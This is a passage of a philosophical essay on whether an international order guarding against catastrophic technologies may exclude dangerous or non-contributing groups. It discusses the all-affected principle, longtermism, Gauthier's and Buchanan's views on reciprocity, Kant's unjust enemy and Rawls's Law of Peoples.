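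Giving everyone a say would hand a veto to those who pose the threat if decisions required unanimity, but under majority voting the group in the example would have only 5 per cent of the votes. Fung and Gray also describe weaker forms of influence than a vote, such as a right to speak or a requirement that decision-makers review the effects on the people concerned. An order could hear a group's case against an embargo without telling the group how to make a pathogen.

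Votes could also be weighted by how much a decision affects each person. The group would then have no extra weight on safety rules against a catastrophe that would kill everyone, but it would have more than 5 per cent of the votes on its own exclusion, because it would bear most of the harm. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* compares this method with Goodin and Ana Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power and let people divide it among decisions as they choose.

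The objection has more force against this proposal. Suppose there are 20 decisions and everyone has 20 votes. If the 400 million people facing exclusion put all their votes on that decision, they cast 8 billion. If the other 7.6 billion people spread their votes evenly, they cast only one each on it, and the group wins. People who feared extinction would probably concentrate their votes too, but a system meant to protect minorities could let a dangerous one prevail.

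A group can have a say without becoming a member. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* presents the all-affected principle as a way to identify who is entitled to democratic inclusion, not as a replacement for membership. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, which is mostly critical of the idea, points out that if rights to participate depend on people's interests, it is not obvious that those rights should be equal. An excluded group might therefore have a right to speak, or a small share of the votes, on decisions that affect it. It is a separate question whether a decision made without the group could still be legitimate.

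### Future people

Longtermists believe that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) sets out the standard argument that future people matter morally, that there may be very many of them, and that people today can predictably affect how the future goes. A conservative estimate of the expected number of future people is 10<sup>14</sup>, or 10,000 for every person alive now. Estimates that allow for space settlement or digital minds range from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>.

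Numbers this large can outweigh the interests of any present group. At 10<sup>14</sup> future people, reducing the risk of extinction by four in a million would save 400 million expected future lives, which equals the population of the group in the example. Some of these people would be the group's descendants, so a longtermist could argue that exclusion serves the group's long-term interests. But the people who died for lack of medicine would not benefit.

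The calculation is open to several objections. On a person-affecting view, bringing new people into existence is neither good nor bad, so the members can't count all those possible lives as a gain. Other critics object to adding up benefits across people, and would give priority to preventing a large harm to one person over preventing smaller harms to any number of others. If exclusion would certainly kill some people while slightly reducing everyone else's chance of dying, these critics might reject it however large the total benefit.

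Very small probabilities are another difficulty. Barrett and Schmidt describe a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and having a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The second option saves 1,000 lives in expectation, but many people think choosing it would be fanatical. Barrett and Schmidt think institutions largely avoid this problem because they have a better chance than individuals of making a difference. Even if that is true of institutions in general, excluding a particular group might still make no measurable difference.

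Theories that tie duties to relationships do not help the longtermist either. Barrett and Schmidt observe that coercion and reciprocity between generations are probably weak and may eventually disappear. If members owe less to foreigners because they share no institutions with them, then by the same reasoning they owe even less to people born thousands of years from now, so they can't consistently discount the interests of foreigners while giving full weight to those of their own distant descendants.

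The survival argument can hold even if only people alive today count. In the earlier example, all 40 million expected lives saved are those of present people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Barrett and Schmidt cite, argue that most longtermist measures against existential risk would be a high priority even if only present people counted. Counting future people makes the biggest difference when exclusion would reduce the risk only slightly, which is when estimates of its effect are least reliable.

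Concern for the distant future can also count against exclusion. Barrett and Schmidt discuss the danger of a totalitarian government making its power permanent, and suggest that free societies are less likely to lock in mistaken values. An order that permanently excluded groups could create a similar danger, especially if it faced no outside rivals and ignored criticism.

If future people each had a vote, their votes would outnumber those of the living by 10,000 to one, and someone alive today would have to cast them. Members who already favoured exclusion could claim that role. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that the all affected principle does not require including future people, because people today cannot affect anyone who lives several generations later. Barrett and Schmidt connect this with the non-identity problem, which arises because present choices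 change who is born, so most distant descendants would not exist if those choices had been different.

### How fear changes who counts

People may accept that outsiders count equally and still fail to treat them that way. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Susan Opotow studied this as "moral exclusion". They describe a "scope of justice", a psychological boundary within which people think moral rules and fairness apply. People outside it seem undeserving of the rights and protections that insiders take for granted.

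In experiments by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, people favoured members of their own group even when he had made the groups as meaningless as possible. Conflict strengthens this bias, so a group that seems threatening is more likely to fall outside the scope of justice. Such moral exclusion can lead to severe violence, but it can also follow it. Members of an order that imposes an embargo could likewise come to think less of the people they were harming, and then find it easier to harm them more.

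Some of the research relied on university students and self-reported attitudes, and it does not show how governments would behave when facing a threat of extinction. But the Ebola quarantines are a real example of how people treat those they fear. Giubilini and colleagues report that quarantined families faced stigma and lost their livelihoods, although they had done nothing wrong.

Members can also overlook outsiders through thoughtlessness, for instance by never counting deaths in the excluded country. Even a small bias could change their decision. In the example where exclusion kills 10 million people, members who unconsciously valued an outsider's life at three-quarters of their own would choose exclusion over inspections, while sincerely believing they had counted everyone.

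## Must a group be able to help or harm others to have a claim to inclusion?

Most people would say that the members of an excluded group have a claim to justice because they are human beings. An older view, which philosophers call justice as reciprocity, makes the claim depend on power. It holds that justice is a deal people strike because each can help or hurt the others, and that those who can do neither have no part in it.

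The view that justice is a deal conflicts with the survival argument, under which being dangerous is a reason to exclude a group. If justice is a deal, a dangerous group has a strong claim to be included because others have so much to gain from making peace with it, while a harmless group with nothing to trade has no claim.

### Pacts against mutual harm

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon reports a popular account of where justice comes from. People gain by wronging others, but they lose more when others wrong them. Those who can't wrong others without being wronged themselves agree not to wrong one another, and they call the terms of their pact "just". Someone strong enough to wrong others safely would have no reason to join.

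Epicurus similarly thought that nothing was just or unjust towards creatures that could not make a contract not to harm one another. In *The Morality of Inclusion*, Buchanan (1993) treats both accounts as "negative" versions of justice as reciprocity, in which people have rights because they can do harm. In "positive" versions, they have rights because they can take part in cooperation that benefits everyone involved.

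In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes avoided leaving anyone out by claiming that people are roughly equal in power, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, replies that this is plainly false of children and of severely disabled people who depend on others for their basic needs. It is also false of many groups. A stateless people of a few thousand can't seriously threaten a great power, though a weapon as easy to make as the one in Bostrom's thought experiment would change that.

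Hobbes's second law of nature says that a person should give up the right to do whatever he likes, if others do the same, as far as he thinks peace and self-defence require. Buchanan takes this to mean that a person has to include only those whose cooperation he needs for his security and a comfortable life, although the law might seem to require including everyone who is willing to join. On Buchanan's reading, the law never obliges a person to act against his own interests. By this reasoning, an international order would have to admit a well-armed rival but could ignore a poor country without an army.

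Buchanan also considers a version in which citizens have weaker, "secondary" obligations to foreigners they deal with indirectly or may cooperate with later. This would protect more excluded groups, but only those that might someday be useful.

David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to resist or to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them and they could own no property. The distinction matters to an excluded population that receives medicine from members of the order. If the population has a right to the medicine, the members wrong it by stopping the shipments, but if they send the medicine out of humanity, it depends on their continued kindness.

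### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most systematic modern version of the view. Gauthier tries to show that people who care only about their own interests still have reason to accept moral rules. They can produce more together than separately, and he calls the extra the cooperative surplus. Each person wants as much of this surplus as possible, but nobody wants to work with a cheat, so people have reason to restrain themselves as long as others do too.

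The parties still have to agree on how to divide the surplus. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, explains Gauthier's answer. Each party compares what it gives up with the most it could have gained, and the parties choose the terms that make the largest relative concession as small as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes a 2013 revision, in which the parties make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. In a simple case, where A and B can produce 100 together and nothing apart, both rules give each of them 50.

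People who cost more than they contribute have no place in the bargain. Gauthier wrote that medical technology increasingly lets society transfer benefits to people who lower average well-being, and that these people are "not party to the moral relationships" his kind of theory supports. He made an exception for the elderly, who have contributed through earlier work. His main concern was disabled people whose care costs more than anything they could produce.

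Many readers find this offensive, but Cook suggests it may be an honest description of how people behave, given how little they do about global poverty. That behavior is evidence about people's motives, but it doesn't show that the poor have no claim on them.

Gauthier does give people some protection before the bargaining starts. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids anyone to better their own position by making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction. Members of an order would violate the proviso by seizing a group's land, but not by declining to share a reactor design.

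An exception allows a person to worsen someone else's position when he must do so to avoid worsening his own. This exception could be large where survival is at stake. For example, a state that bombed a foreign laboratory could claim it was only protecting itself from a loss.

### When arming pays

Suppose A and B together produce 100, and a third party, C, can neither add to this nor do any harm. If justice depends on reciprocity, C has no claim, so A and B offer it nothing.

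C then spends 10 on a weapon with an expected harm of 30 to A and B. A and B now gain by admitting C if its share is below 30, and C gains if its share is above 10. In the table, they settle on 20.

| Situation | A and B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is unarmed and excluded | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| C is armed and excluded | 70 | −10 | 60 |
| C is armed and admitted | 80 | 10 | 90 |

C needs and produces no more than before. It gets a share only because it has become dangerous, and the 10 it spent on the weapon is wasted. Other outsiders would have the same reason to arm. If three outsiders armed and each received 20, A and B would keep only 40 of their 100, and the outsiders would have spent 30 on weapons.

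A and B could instead pay C 15 in advance not to arm. They would keep 85, and both sides would do better than if C bought the weapon and received 20. But A and B have no reason to make this offer to an outsider that can't afford a weapon, so the poorest still get nothing.

A and B might also use force. If they could disable the weapon for 5, they would never give C more than 5 to leave them alone, so C would not spend 10 to get the weapon. C would then have neither the weapon nor any claim to a share. A real government in C's position would have a strong reason to turn away weapons inspectors, because disarming would forfeit its claim to everything else the order offered.

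In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" was a conception of justice. People adopt principles of justice so that force and cunning won't settle their disputes, and a principle that gives more to those who can intimidate others defeats this purpose.

A bargaining advantage can come from the other side's need as well as from violence. Stark gives the example of Marty and Mary, who will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it. Marty is desperate for money and Mary hardly cares, so she can hold out for $75. Both gain and both agree, but on Rawls's view the division is unjust because it reflects Mary's bargaining strength. An international order could similarly offer a poor country harsh terms that it is too poor to refuse.

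In Rawls's theory, the parties choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or power. Parties who might turn out to be C would have good reason to reject a rule that gave C nothing unless C armed itself.

A defender of reciprocity could reply that states do make concessions to dangerous rivals, and that this is better than fighting them. In the example, A and B are better off admitting an armed C than excluding it. This makes admission prudent, but it doesn't prove that C had no claim when it was harmless.

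### Buchanan's two objections

Buchanan's 1990 article *Justice as Reciprocity Versus Subject-Centered Justice* contrasts two views of what a person's rights depend on. Under justice as reciprocity, they depend on what he calls strategic capacities, meaning abilities to benefit or harm others. Under subject-centred justice, they depend on other features, such as the capacity to reason or to suffer. C has these features whether or not it owns a weapon, so buying one can't create its basic claim to justice.

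Subject-centred theories differ in how well they protect people. Kantians hold that anyone capable of rational agency has rights. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being, but Buchanan points out that they might withhold rights from some severely disabled people if this increased overall well-being. A utilitarian would therefore count C's interests but might still exclude C.

Buchanan's 1993 paper is about choosing whom to cooperate with. Old states were breaking up, and in some places the "haves" could secede from the "have nots" or refuse to include them in a new state. He asks whether self-interest alone could justify this. Someone who thinks that duties of justice arise only between people who cooperate will find it hard to object, because those left out are not yet partners. But if people have claims before any cooperation begins, the choice of partners can be unjust.

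A group's ability to contribute also depends partly on other people's choices. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, notes that someone who can't walk is disabled in a society full of stairs but much less so in one with ramps. Similarly, a landlocked country can export little if its neighbours close their roads. If the members of an order have made rules that prevent a group from contributing, they can hardly justify excluding it for contributing nothing.

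Buchanan adds that people who have cooperated for a long time may have special duties to each other even if there is no general duty of inclusion. They may come to rely on the arrangement, and it would then be wrong for one side to end it without compensation or time to adjust. An order that had supplied a country with vaccines for decades would therefore need a stronger justification to cut that country off than to turn away a newcomer.

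The powerful may still ask why they should accept principles that make them worse off. Gauthier thinks a principle is justified only if it serves the interests of everyone it applies to. Buchanan thinks this standard is too strict, since even those who profit most from injustice would have to gain from ending it. By that standard, a slave owner's losses would be a good argument against abolition.

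Other considerations can still outweigh a claim to inclusion. Someone who accepts subject-centred justice might agree that C should not have a dangerous technology, but would not accept that C's inability to harm others justifies withholding medicine from it.

### Keeping threats out of the bargain

Gauthier avoids rewarding C's weapon by leaving threats out of the baseline, the position the parties start from and return to if they fail to agree. One of his reasons is that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a rational party wouldn't do it. He also thinks rational parties would commit in advance to not making threats, because everyone does better without them.

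Gauthier also makes a practical argument. As Cook explains it, weak parties who sign an agreement out of desperation have no reason to keep it willingly, so the strong would have to force them to comply, which is expensive and unreliable.

If threats don't count, A and B keep the whole 100 whether or not C is armed, so C has no incentive to arm. But C still gets nothing, because it contributes nothing to the surplus.

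Gauthier's first reason is also weaker when a technology could cause a disaster by accident. A laboratory can leak a deadly pathogen without anyone deciding to carry out a threat. If the expected harm of 30 came from accidents, A and B would still want to pay C to close the laboratory, and other outsiders would notice.

Buchanan calls the proviso ad hoc. Gauthier's theory is attractive because it is supposed to derive morality from self-interest without assuming any moral judgments, but the proviso brings some in to make the results less harsh. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf similarly argues that Gauthier's baseline already includes property rights, which should be a result of the bargain.

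Gauthier can answer that self-interested people have good reason to respect the proviso because they want stable agreements. This gives A and B, who need each other's willing cooperation, a reason to respect it in dealing with each other, but not in dealing with C, whose cooperation they can do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ruling out past domination would still leave unequal talents, which could let some people dominate others again.

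### Those who never contribute

The vulnerability objection is that justice can't exclude people simply because they are vulnerable. As Eriksson explains, people can be vulnerable in two senses. Some can't add to what others produce, and some can't threaten or inconvenience anyone. C is vulnerable in both senses until it buys the weapon.

In *Strategic Justice* (2019), Vanderschraaf tries to answer the objection without giving up self-interest. He imagines people who meet in pairs over many rounds. In each round, one person may be a provider, who produces a good and decides how much to offer the other. An active recipient can reject a low offer and destroy the good, but an inactive recipient can do nothing. People change roles at random, so today's provider may later be an inactive recipient.

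To discourage selfish providers, Vanderschraaf adds punishment. Anyone who gives an innocent partner less than half becomes "guilty", and others then offer that person nothing and reject their offers. Under these rules, it can be in everyone's interest to share equally, even with people who are inactive at the time. In one version, a provider who only meets inactive recipients still benefits from the rule as long as he is inactive himself more than about 29 per cent of the time.

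States could insure each other in a similar way. A country that sends aid after an earthquake abroad may need help with a flood a few years later, so it has a selfish reason to support a rule of helping whoever is in trouble.

Eriksson's objection concerns those who are always inactive. Others can usually identify them and would be better off sharing only among themselves. If ten parties divide 100 equally, including one that never contributes, each gets 10. If the other nine exclude it, they get about 11 each. The nine also have no selfish reason to punish anyone for refusing to share with it. Vanderschraaf's model shows that sharing can be stable once such punishments exist, but not why self-interested people would introduce them.

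Vanderschraaf avoids this result by requiring contributions only from people who can make them. Eriksson finds the resulting theory promising but thinks it now relies little on mutual advantage. The requirement is a moral assumption, and Vanderschraaf accuses Gauthier of making the same kind of assumption.

Some philosophers argue instead that everyone does contribute. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that severely disabled people can contribute by trusting others, which makes society more trusting. Eriksson doubts that the benefit to others would always exceed the cost of care, and observes that people without disabilities can be trusting too.

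Another suggestion is that people contribute by obeying the law, but restraint is worth little to others when it comes from someone who could do little damage. Similarly, if a treaty rewarded states for giving up a weapon, a state with an advanced weapons programme could demand a great deal, while one without any physicists could demand nothing. The nuclear treaties raise a similar worry because they give privileges to states that already had the bomb.

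The economist Robert Sugden accepts that people should help the vulnerable but, like Hume on "gentle usage", denies that this is a duty of justice. The difference between duties of justice and duties of aid may be smaller than it seems, because a state can enforce duties of aid too. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, attributes this point to Jonathan Quong, who uses it to defend support for severely disabled people. No comparable authority can compel the members of an international order to help those outside it, so an excluded group would have more reason to worry about whether it was receiving justice or charity.

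### Unable or unwilling

Rawls's theory has a version of the same problem. He held that people have claims because they are persons, with a sense of justice and a conception of how they want to live. But he also accepted Hume's idea that questions of justice arise between people of roughly equal ability, none of whom can dominate the rest. In later work he assumed instead that all citizens can cooperate fully over a complete life. If being a person is enough to have a claim, it is hard to see why ability should matter.

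Stark accepts both ideas. Everyone has a claim to justice as a person, whether or not they can contribute. Reciprocity applies only between people who can cooperate, because it protects contributors from being exploited by others who take without giving. People who can't cooperate need separate principles, which would meet their needs without damaging their self-respect. If this also applied to groups, C's lack of a contribution might affect the size of its share but could not remove its claim.

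Stark acknowledges that Rawls's theory doesn't supply these separate principles. Eva Kittay prefers a single set of principles for everyone, with dependency included from the start. Stark worries that one set could not be justified both to people who contribute and to those who can't.

Cook objects to what he calls "differential inclusion", where people who can't contribute receive protection but not equal standing. He thinks that helping them because they are needy treats them as inferiors. He would lower the requirement for equal standing to the ability to share goals, as a small child and an adult do when they put away toys together. Each comes to rely on the other, which can create duties between them without a formal agreement.

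This condition still excludes people in a persistent vegetative state and many animals, but any human population would meet it. Even hostile states can share a goal, such as avoiding an accidental war. It is less clear how much Cook's proposal would give them. Two states that rely on each other to prevent a war may have a duty not to let each other down, but it doesn't follow that they must share their wealth or technology.

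Lister keeps a requirement of reciprocity but applies it only to those who can meet it. He argues that people share fairly in order to recognise each other as equals, so failing to contribute shows disrespect only when someone is able to contribute. The duty to share fairly therefore depends on some assurance that others would do the same if they could. The duties not to kill or torture, and to rescue people when this takes little sacrifice, don't depend on that assurance. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* develops the same idea as a way to reconcile reciprocity with subject-centred justice.

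Lister applies his argument to foreigners as well. A rich country must help to establish just international institutions, whatever others do, but it need not share its wealth equally before those institutions exist. It also cannot excuse itself by pointing to other rich countries that give nothing, because what it owes a poorer country depends on whether that country would share fairly if their positions were reversed.

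An order that adopted this test could not exclude C for being poor and weak. It might owe less to a wealthy state that refused any restraint, though it still could not let that state's people starve. The test is difficult to apply because a poor government cannot prove what it would do if it were rich, and members who would rather not share can always assume that it would refuse restraint.

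## May an order exclude those who reject its terms?

A government has a good complaint against exclusion if it is willing to keep an order's rules but lacks the means, and a weaker one if it could keep them but refuses, because it then wants the benefit of restraints that it will not accept itself. The same problem arises within a country when some citizens use their freedom to attack everyone else's.

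### Tolerating the intolerant

The philosopher Karl Popper described the "paradox of tolerance" in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A society that tolerates even those who would destroy tolerance by force may lose its tolerance altogether. Popper thought it would be very unwise to suppress intolerant ideas as long as argument and public opinion kept them in check. But he wanted a society to claim the right to use force if necessary, because an intolerant movement may forbid its followers to listen to arguments and teach them to answer with fists or pistols.

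In section 35 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that an intolerant sect has no grounds to complain if others do not tolerate it. People can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves, and a sect that would ban other religions does not accept religious freedom. But he did not think this gives others a right to suppress the sect. They may restrict its freedom only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger.

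A government that would exclude other states if it had the power can hardly protest when they exclude it, but that alone does not justify excluding it. The other states also need evidence that it is dangerous.

Rawls also hoped that members of the sect would come to value freedom by living under it. A government with a stable constitution can usually wait for this, unless the sect is already very strong or growing very fast. Waiting is riskier when a single act could kill billions of people, so the members of an order could have good reason to act earlier than a government facing an intolerant sect. They would still need evidence about what the group can do and is likely to do, because a state does not endanger anyone merely by having newspapers that denounce the order every day.

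### Containing unreasonable citizens

In his later work, Rawls called citizens "reasonable" if they offer others fair terms of cooperation as equals and accept that sincere people will disagree about religion and how to live. Some citizens will always reject this. Rawls wrote in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that doctrines rejecting democratic freedoms give society the practical task of containing them "like war and disease", but he said little about how to do this.

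In the philosopher Jonathan Quong's view, unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary rights of citizenship, but these rights do not protect activities that aim to deny other people's equal standing. In the 3:16am interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he gives the example of neo-Nazis who march to proclaim that some of their fellow citizens are not equals. He thinks they have no protected right to do this, just as people have no right to steal from those whose interests they consider worthless. On this view, the neo-Nazis would still have a right to a fair trial and could march against higher bus fares like anyone else.

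Pennanen (2015), in *Political liberalism and the preventive containment of unreasonable beliefs and behavior*, raises significant worries about Quong's case for acting preventively. One difficulty is that officials must judge a group's aims before it has harmed anyone, and they may mistake a harsh critic for an enemy of equality.

Many liberals hold that a state may coerce people only for reasons accessible to all citizens. Van Schoelandt (2014), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, discusses the objection that such a state could not legitimately stop deeply illiberal people from violating others' basic rights, because those people would not accept its reasons. Liberals can answer that the state owes its justification only to reasonable citizens. This answer meets the objection, but it gives great power to whoever decides who is reasonable.

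Containment also becomes harder as the group grows. Badano and Nuti's *Under Pressure* links this problem to the rise of right-wing populist parties in Europe, such as the Dansk Folkeparti, which won 21.1 per cent of the vote in Denmark's 2015 election. A policy designed for a small fringe may not work for a fifth of the electorate. Similarly, an order can isolate a small country far more easily than a large one.

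If Quong is right, a person who rejects fair terms loses protection for particular activities but keeps his place in society. An international order that applied this view to states would stop a state's dangerous research but not its trade in food and medicine.

### Kant's unjust enemy

No government has authority over all states in the way that a state has authority over its intolerant citizens. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, considered this the main problem of international relations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he thought every rational being had a right to freedom and a duty to enter a "civil condition", a shared system of law that secures this freedom. Without one, people are in a state of nature, where everyone judges his own disputes.

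States are in a state of nature with each other. Kant called this condition "in the highest degree unjust in itself" even when nobody is fighting. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* explains that he thought so because war could break out at any moment. He concluded that neighbouring states are "bound to abandon such a condition" and form a federation, as Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* recounts.

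In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that a person or people outside any shared law wrongs a neighbour merely by living nearby, because the neighbour has no assurance of safety. The neighbour may press them either to accept a shared law or to move away. If a technology could kill everyone on Earth, moving away would not make the neighbour safe. The nearest equivalent would be to give up the technology, so a state would have to either accept common safeguards or close its laboratories.

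Kant was reluctant to apply this argument to states. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote that states already have a lawful constitution at home, and that others therefore have no right to force them under a wider one. He recommended a federation that states would join freely. Anyone who uses the footnote to defend coercing a state has to answer this passage. They could reply that Kant feared a single power would absorb all the others, and that a rule about dangerous laboratories need not lead to that.

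In section 60 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant allowed more force against an "unjust enemy", a state whose words or deeds reveal a principle that would make peace impossible if every state followed it. His example is a state that breaks public treaties. Such a breach threatens the freedom of all nations, so they may unite to take away the offender's power to do it again.

Kant held that other states may not divide up an unjust enemy's territory and make the state disappear. Its people keep their original right to form a state, although other states may require them to adopt a constitution less inclined to war. Kant published this two years after Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided what was left of Poland. Of the four kinds of exclusion, he would allow denying an unjust enemy a technology, but not treating its people as medieval Iceland treated a full outlaw.

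Santiago Oropeza (2022), in *Kant and the Laws of War*, calls the unjust enemy a controversial figure. A powerful state could call almost any rival an unjust enemy, and in a state of nature there is no court to correct it. Kant noticed that the phrase is odd, because every state in the state of nature acts unjustly to some extent.

### Rawls's Society of Peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) developed Kant's idea of a federation. He asked what foreign policy a reasonably just liberal country should follow, and in particular which other countries it should tolerate. He wrote of "peoples" rather than "states" because he thought a people could limit its own interests out of fairness to others, whereas states as traditionally understood pursue power and wealth.

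His argument has two main steps. In the first, representatives of liberal peoples meet behind a veil of ignorance, this time without knowing how large, strong or rich their own people is. Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, lists the eight principles they adopt:

1. Peoples are free and independent.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in each other's affairs.
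5. They go to war only in self-defence.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They assist peoples whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government.

In the second step, representatives of "decent" peoples meet separately and adopt the same principles. A decent people is not liberal, but it has no aggressive aims and its legal system protects human rights. Its law must also place genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, and judges and officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law serves a common idea of justice. The government must consult every group in society and reply seriously to dissent.

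Rawls illustrates this with an invented Muslim country, Kazanistan. Muslims hold the highest political offices, but followers of other religions may worship freely and command troops. Dissent there has led to important reforms in women's rights. Rawls does not claim that Kazanistan is perfectly just.

His short list of human rights includes life and subsistence, freedom from slavery, personal property, similar treatment of similar cases, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion. It does not include a right to vote or require equal liberty of conscience for all faiths.

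Rawls thinks liberal peoples should accept decent ones as full members of what he calls the Society of Peoples, because refusing them respect would cause bitterness and make them less likely to reform. He even opposes having an organisation such as the United Nations offer its members incentives to become more liberal, because this would cause conflict among them.

He describes five kinds of society in all.

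| Kind of society | Why it is in or out | How members treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | Just enough at home, and keeps the Law of Peoples | As an equal member |
| Decent people | Not liberal, but passes the tests above | As an equal member |
| Benevolent absolutism | Peaceful and honours human rights, but gives its people no real part in politics | Leave it alone; it may defend itself |
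| Burdened society | Its history, resources or culture make good government very difficult | Assist it |
| Outlaw state | Aggressive, or violates human rights | Do not tolerate it |

Rawls holds that the duty to assist a burdened society ends once it can maintain liberal or decent institutions. Tan (2001), in *Critical Notice*, explains that Rawls opposes further transfers of wealth from richer peoples because he thinks these would penalise countries that had managed their affairs well.

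Rawls suggests that members first criticise an outlaw state publicly, through the United Nations or an alliance of their own. They may also deny it economic help and keep it out of arrangements that benefit everyone else. They may fight it in self-defence, and if its human rights violations are grave, they may impose sanctions and eventually intervene by force. They may keep some nuclear weapons to deter outlaw states and stop them from getting their own. Rawls's long-term aim is for every society to become a full member, so these exclusions are in principle temporary.

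Huseby argues that a benevolent absolutism could accept all eight principles and still not qualify, because it denies its people a meaningful political role. Members of the order have no reason to assist such a state, since it is able to change, and no right to impose sanctions on it, since it honours human rights. Huseby considers admitting these states but thinks this would strain liberal tolerance. He proposes instead to treat a meaningful political role as a human right, which would allow members to impose sanctions.

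An order whose purpose is survival would lose more than it gained by excluding a king who opens his laboratories to inspectors and keeps his treaties. He has met the terms that protect everyone else, so the members would be excluding him for the kind of state he rules, and they would lose a cooperative partner.

### A state that will not comply and one that cannot

Suppose two countries, Norvia and Calder, each have ten laboratories with machines that could make a virus capable of killing billions. Neither country plans to use such a virus as a weapon. Proper locks, staff checks and screening of orders would cost each country $400 million a year. Norvia could afford these safeguards, which would take 0.05 per cent of its $800 billion economy, but refuses to adopt them. Calder wants them but can't pay, because they would take 10 per cent of its $4 billion economy.

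The two countries pose the same danger, and Calder's poverty would not make a virus that escaped from it any less deadly. But what the members may do about that danger is different for each country.

Calder resembles a burdened society, and on Rawls's view the members should help it. If their economies together produced $80 trillion a year, the full cost of its safeguards would be one part in 200,000 of that. But training the staff might take several years, and the laboratories would be unsafe in the meantime. The members could ask Calder to close them and buy the DNA it needs from supervised companies abroad, at a price it could afford. Calder would go without the technology for a time but still have the medicines made with it and a say in the rules.

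Norvia is a harder case than it first appears because, if it is peaceful and honours human rights, it isn't an outlaw state on Rawls's usual description. He also holds that a society's respect for human rights is enough to rule out forceful intervention, including economic sanctions. Taken literally, his theory leaves the members very few means of acting against such a country, even if its laboratories are leaky.

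The obvious fix is to add a ninth principle requiring peoples to secure any technology that could destroy the others. Tan notes that Rawls did not regard his eight principles as complete. Representatives behind the veil of ignorance would have good reason to agree to this one, since an accident anywhere could kill their own people. But they would not know whether they represented a country like Norvia or one like Calder, so they would probably insist that richer peoples pay for those that couldn't afford to. Norvia would then be refusing to comply with a reasonable law. Being a democracy would not excuse it, because Rawls accepts that a liberal society can become an outlaw state.

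Kant's test for an unjust enemy distinguishes the two countries in a similar way. Norvia, unlike Calder, acts on the principle that a state may leave such laboratories unsecured if it prefers to. Nobody could be safe if every state followed that principle.

Real governments are harder to classify as unable or unwilling to comply. One test is to offer free help, such as money and technicians. If a government accepts, it was probably unable to comply before, and if it refuses, it is probably unwilling. But Norvia might turn inspectors away because it believes they are spies. The members could then propose inspectors from a neutral country, and a second refusal would be better evidence that Norvia is unwilling.

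The terms must also be reasonable. Rawls requires those who propose terms to think it at least reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal parties, not out of weakness or under pressure. If the members left their own laboratories unsecured, or used inspections to steal commercial secrets, Norvia could reject their terms without being unreasonable.

Offering help can also create bad incentives, as in the earlier example where an outsider armed itself to gain a share. A country that could afford its own safeguards might neglect them, hoping that others would pay. Members can limit this by judging a country's ability to pay by its income rather than the condition of its laboratories.

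### Peoples or persons

The cosmopolitan Thomas Pogge thinks Rawls made the wrong parties the subject of international justice. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, he points out that only the interests of individuals count in Rawls's theory of a single society, but in the international theory they don't count at all. The representatives of each people care only about whether it can remain independent and well ordered.

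It is also unclear who counts as a people. Pogge mentions the Kurds, the Chechens, the Maori and the Sami, whose communities cross state borders or lie within them. An order of peoples could overlook a whole population because its members have no government to speak for them.

The original agreement includes only liberal and decent peoples. Burdened societies, benevolent absolutisms and outlaw states have no representative in it, though its principles govern how members will treat them. Theofilopoulou (2019) finds that social contract theories generally leave out those whose consent they do not require, including children and unreasonable citizens. She thinks Rawls's approach can still be defended, but that each excluded group needs its own solution. In the example, the representatives would have to consider what the rules would mean for someone living in Calder, and perhaps in Norvia.

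Rawls replies that an agreement among all the world's individuals would begin by giving everyone the rights of a citizen in a liberal democracy. Liberal peoples would then have to regard every other kind of society as unacceptable before asking whether some of those societies deserved respect.

Pogge answers that liberal and decent governments both claim to care about their people's well-being, so the representatives could give weight to the interests that both recognise without making every society liberal. This seems right, at least for survival and health, which matter to people in Kazanistan as much as to anyone in a democracy. Representatives who counted these interests would want to know how many people an embargo would kill, as well as whether the country would remain independent.

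Pogge also criticises the way Rawls holds a people responsible for its past choices. How much a bad decision harms a country depends partly on international rules. Under some rules a poor country can recover quickly, while under others richer countries use their bargaining power to hold it back. If the members drafted trade rules that helped keep Calder poor, they are partly responsible for its inability to secure its laboratories.

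### Whether Rawls tolerates too much

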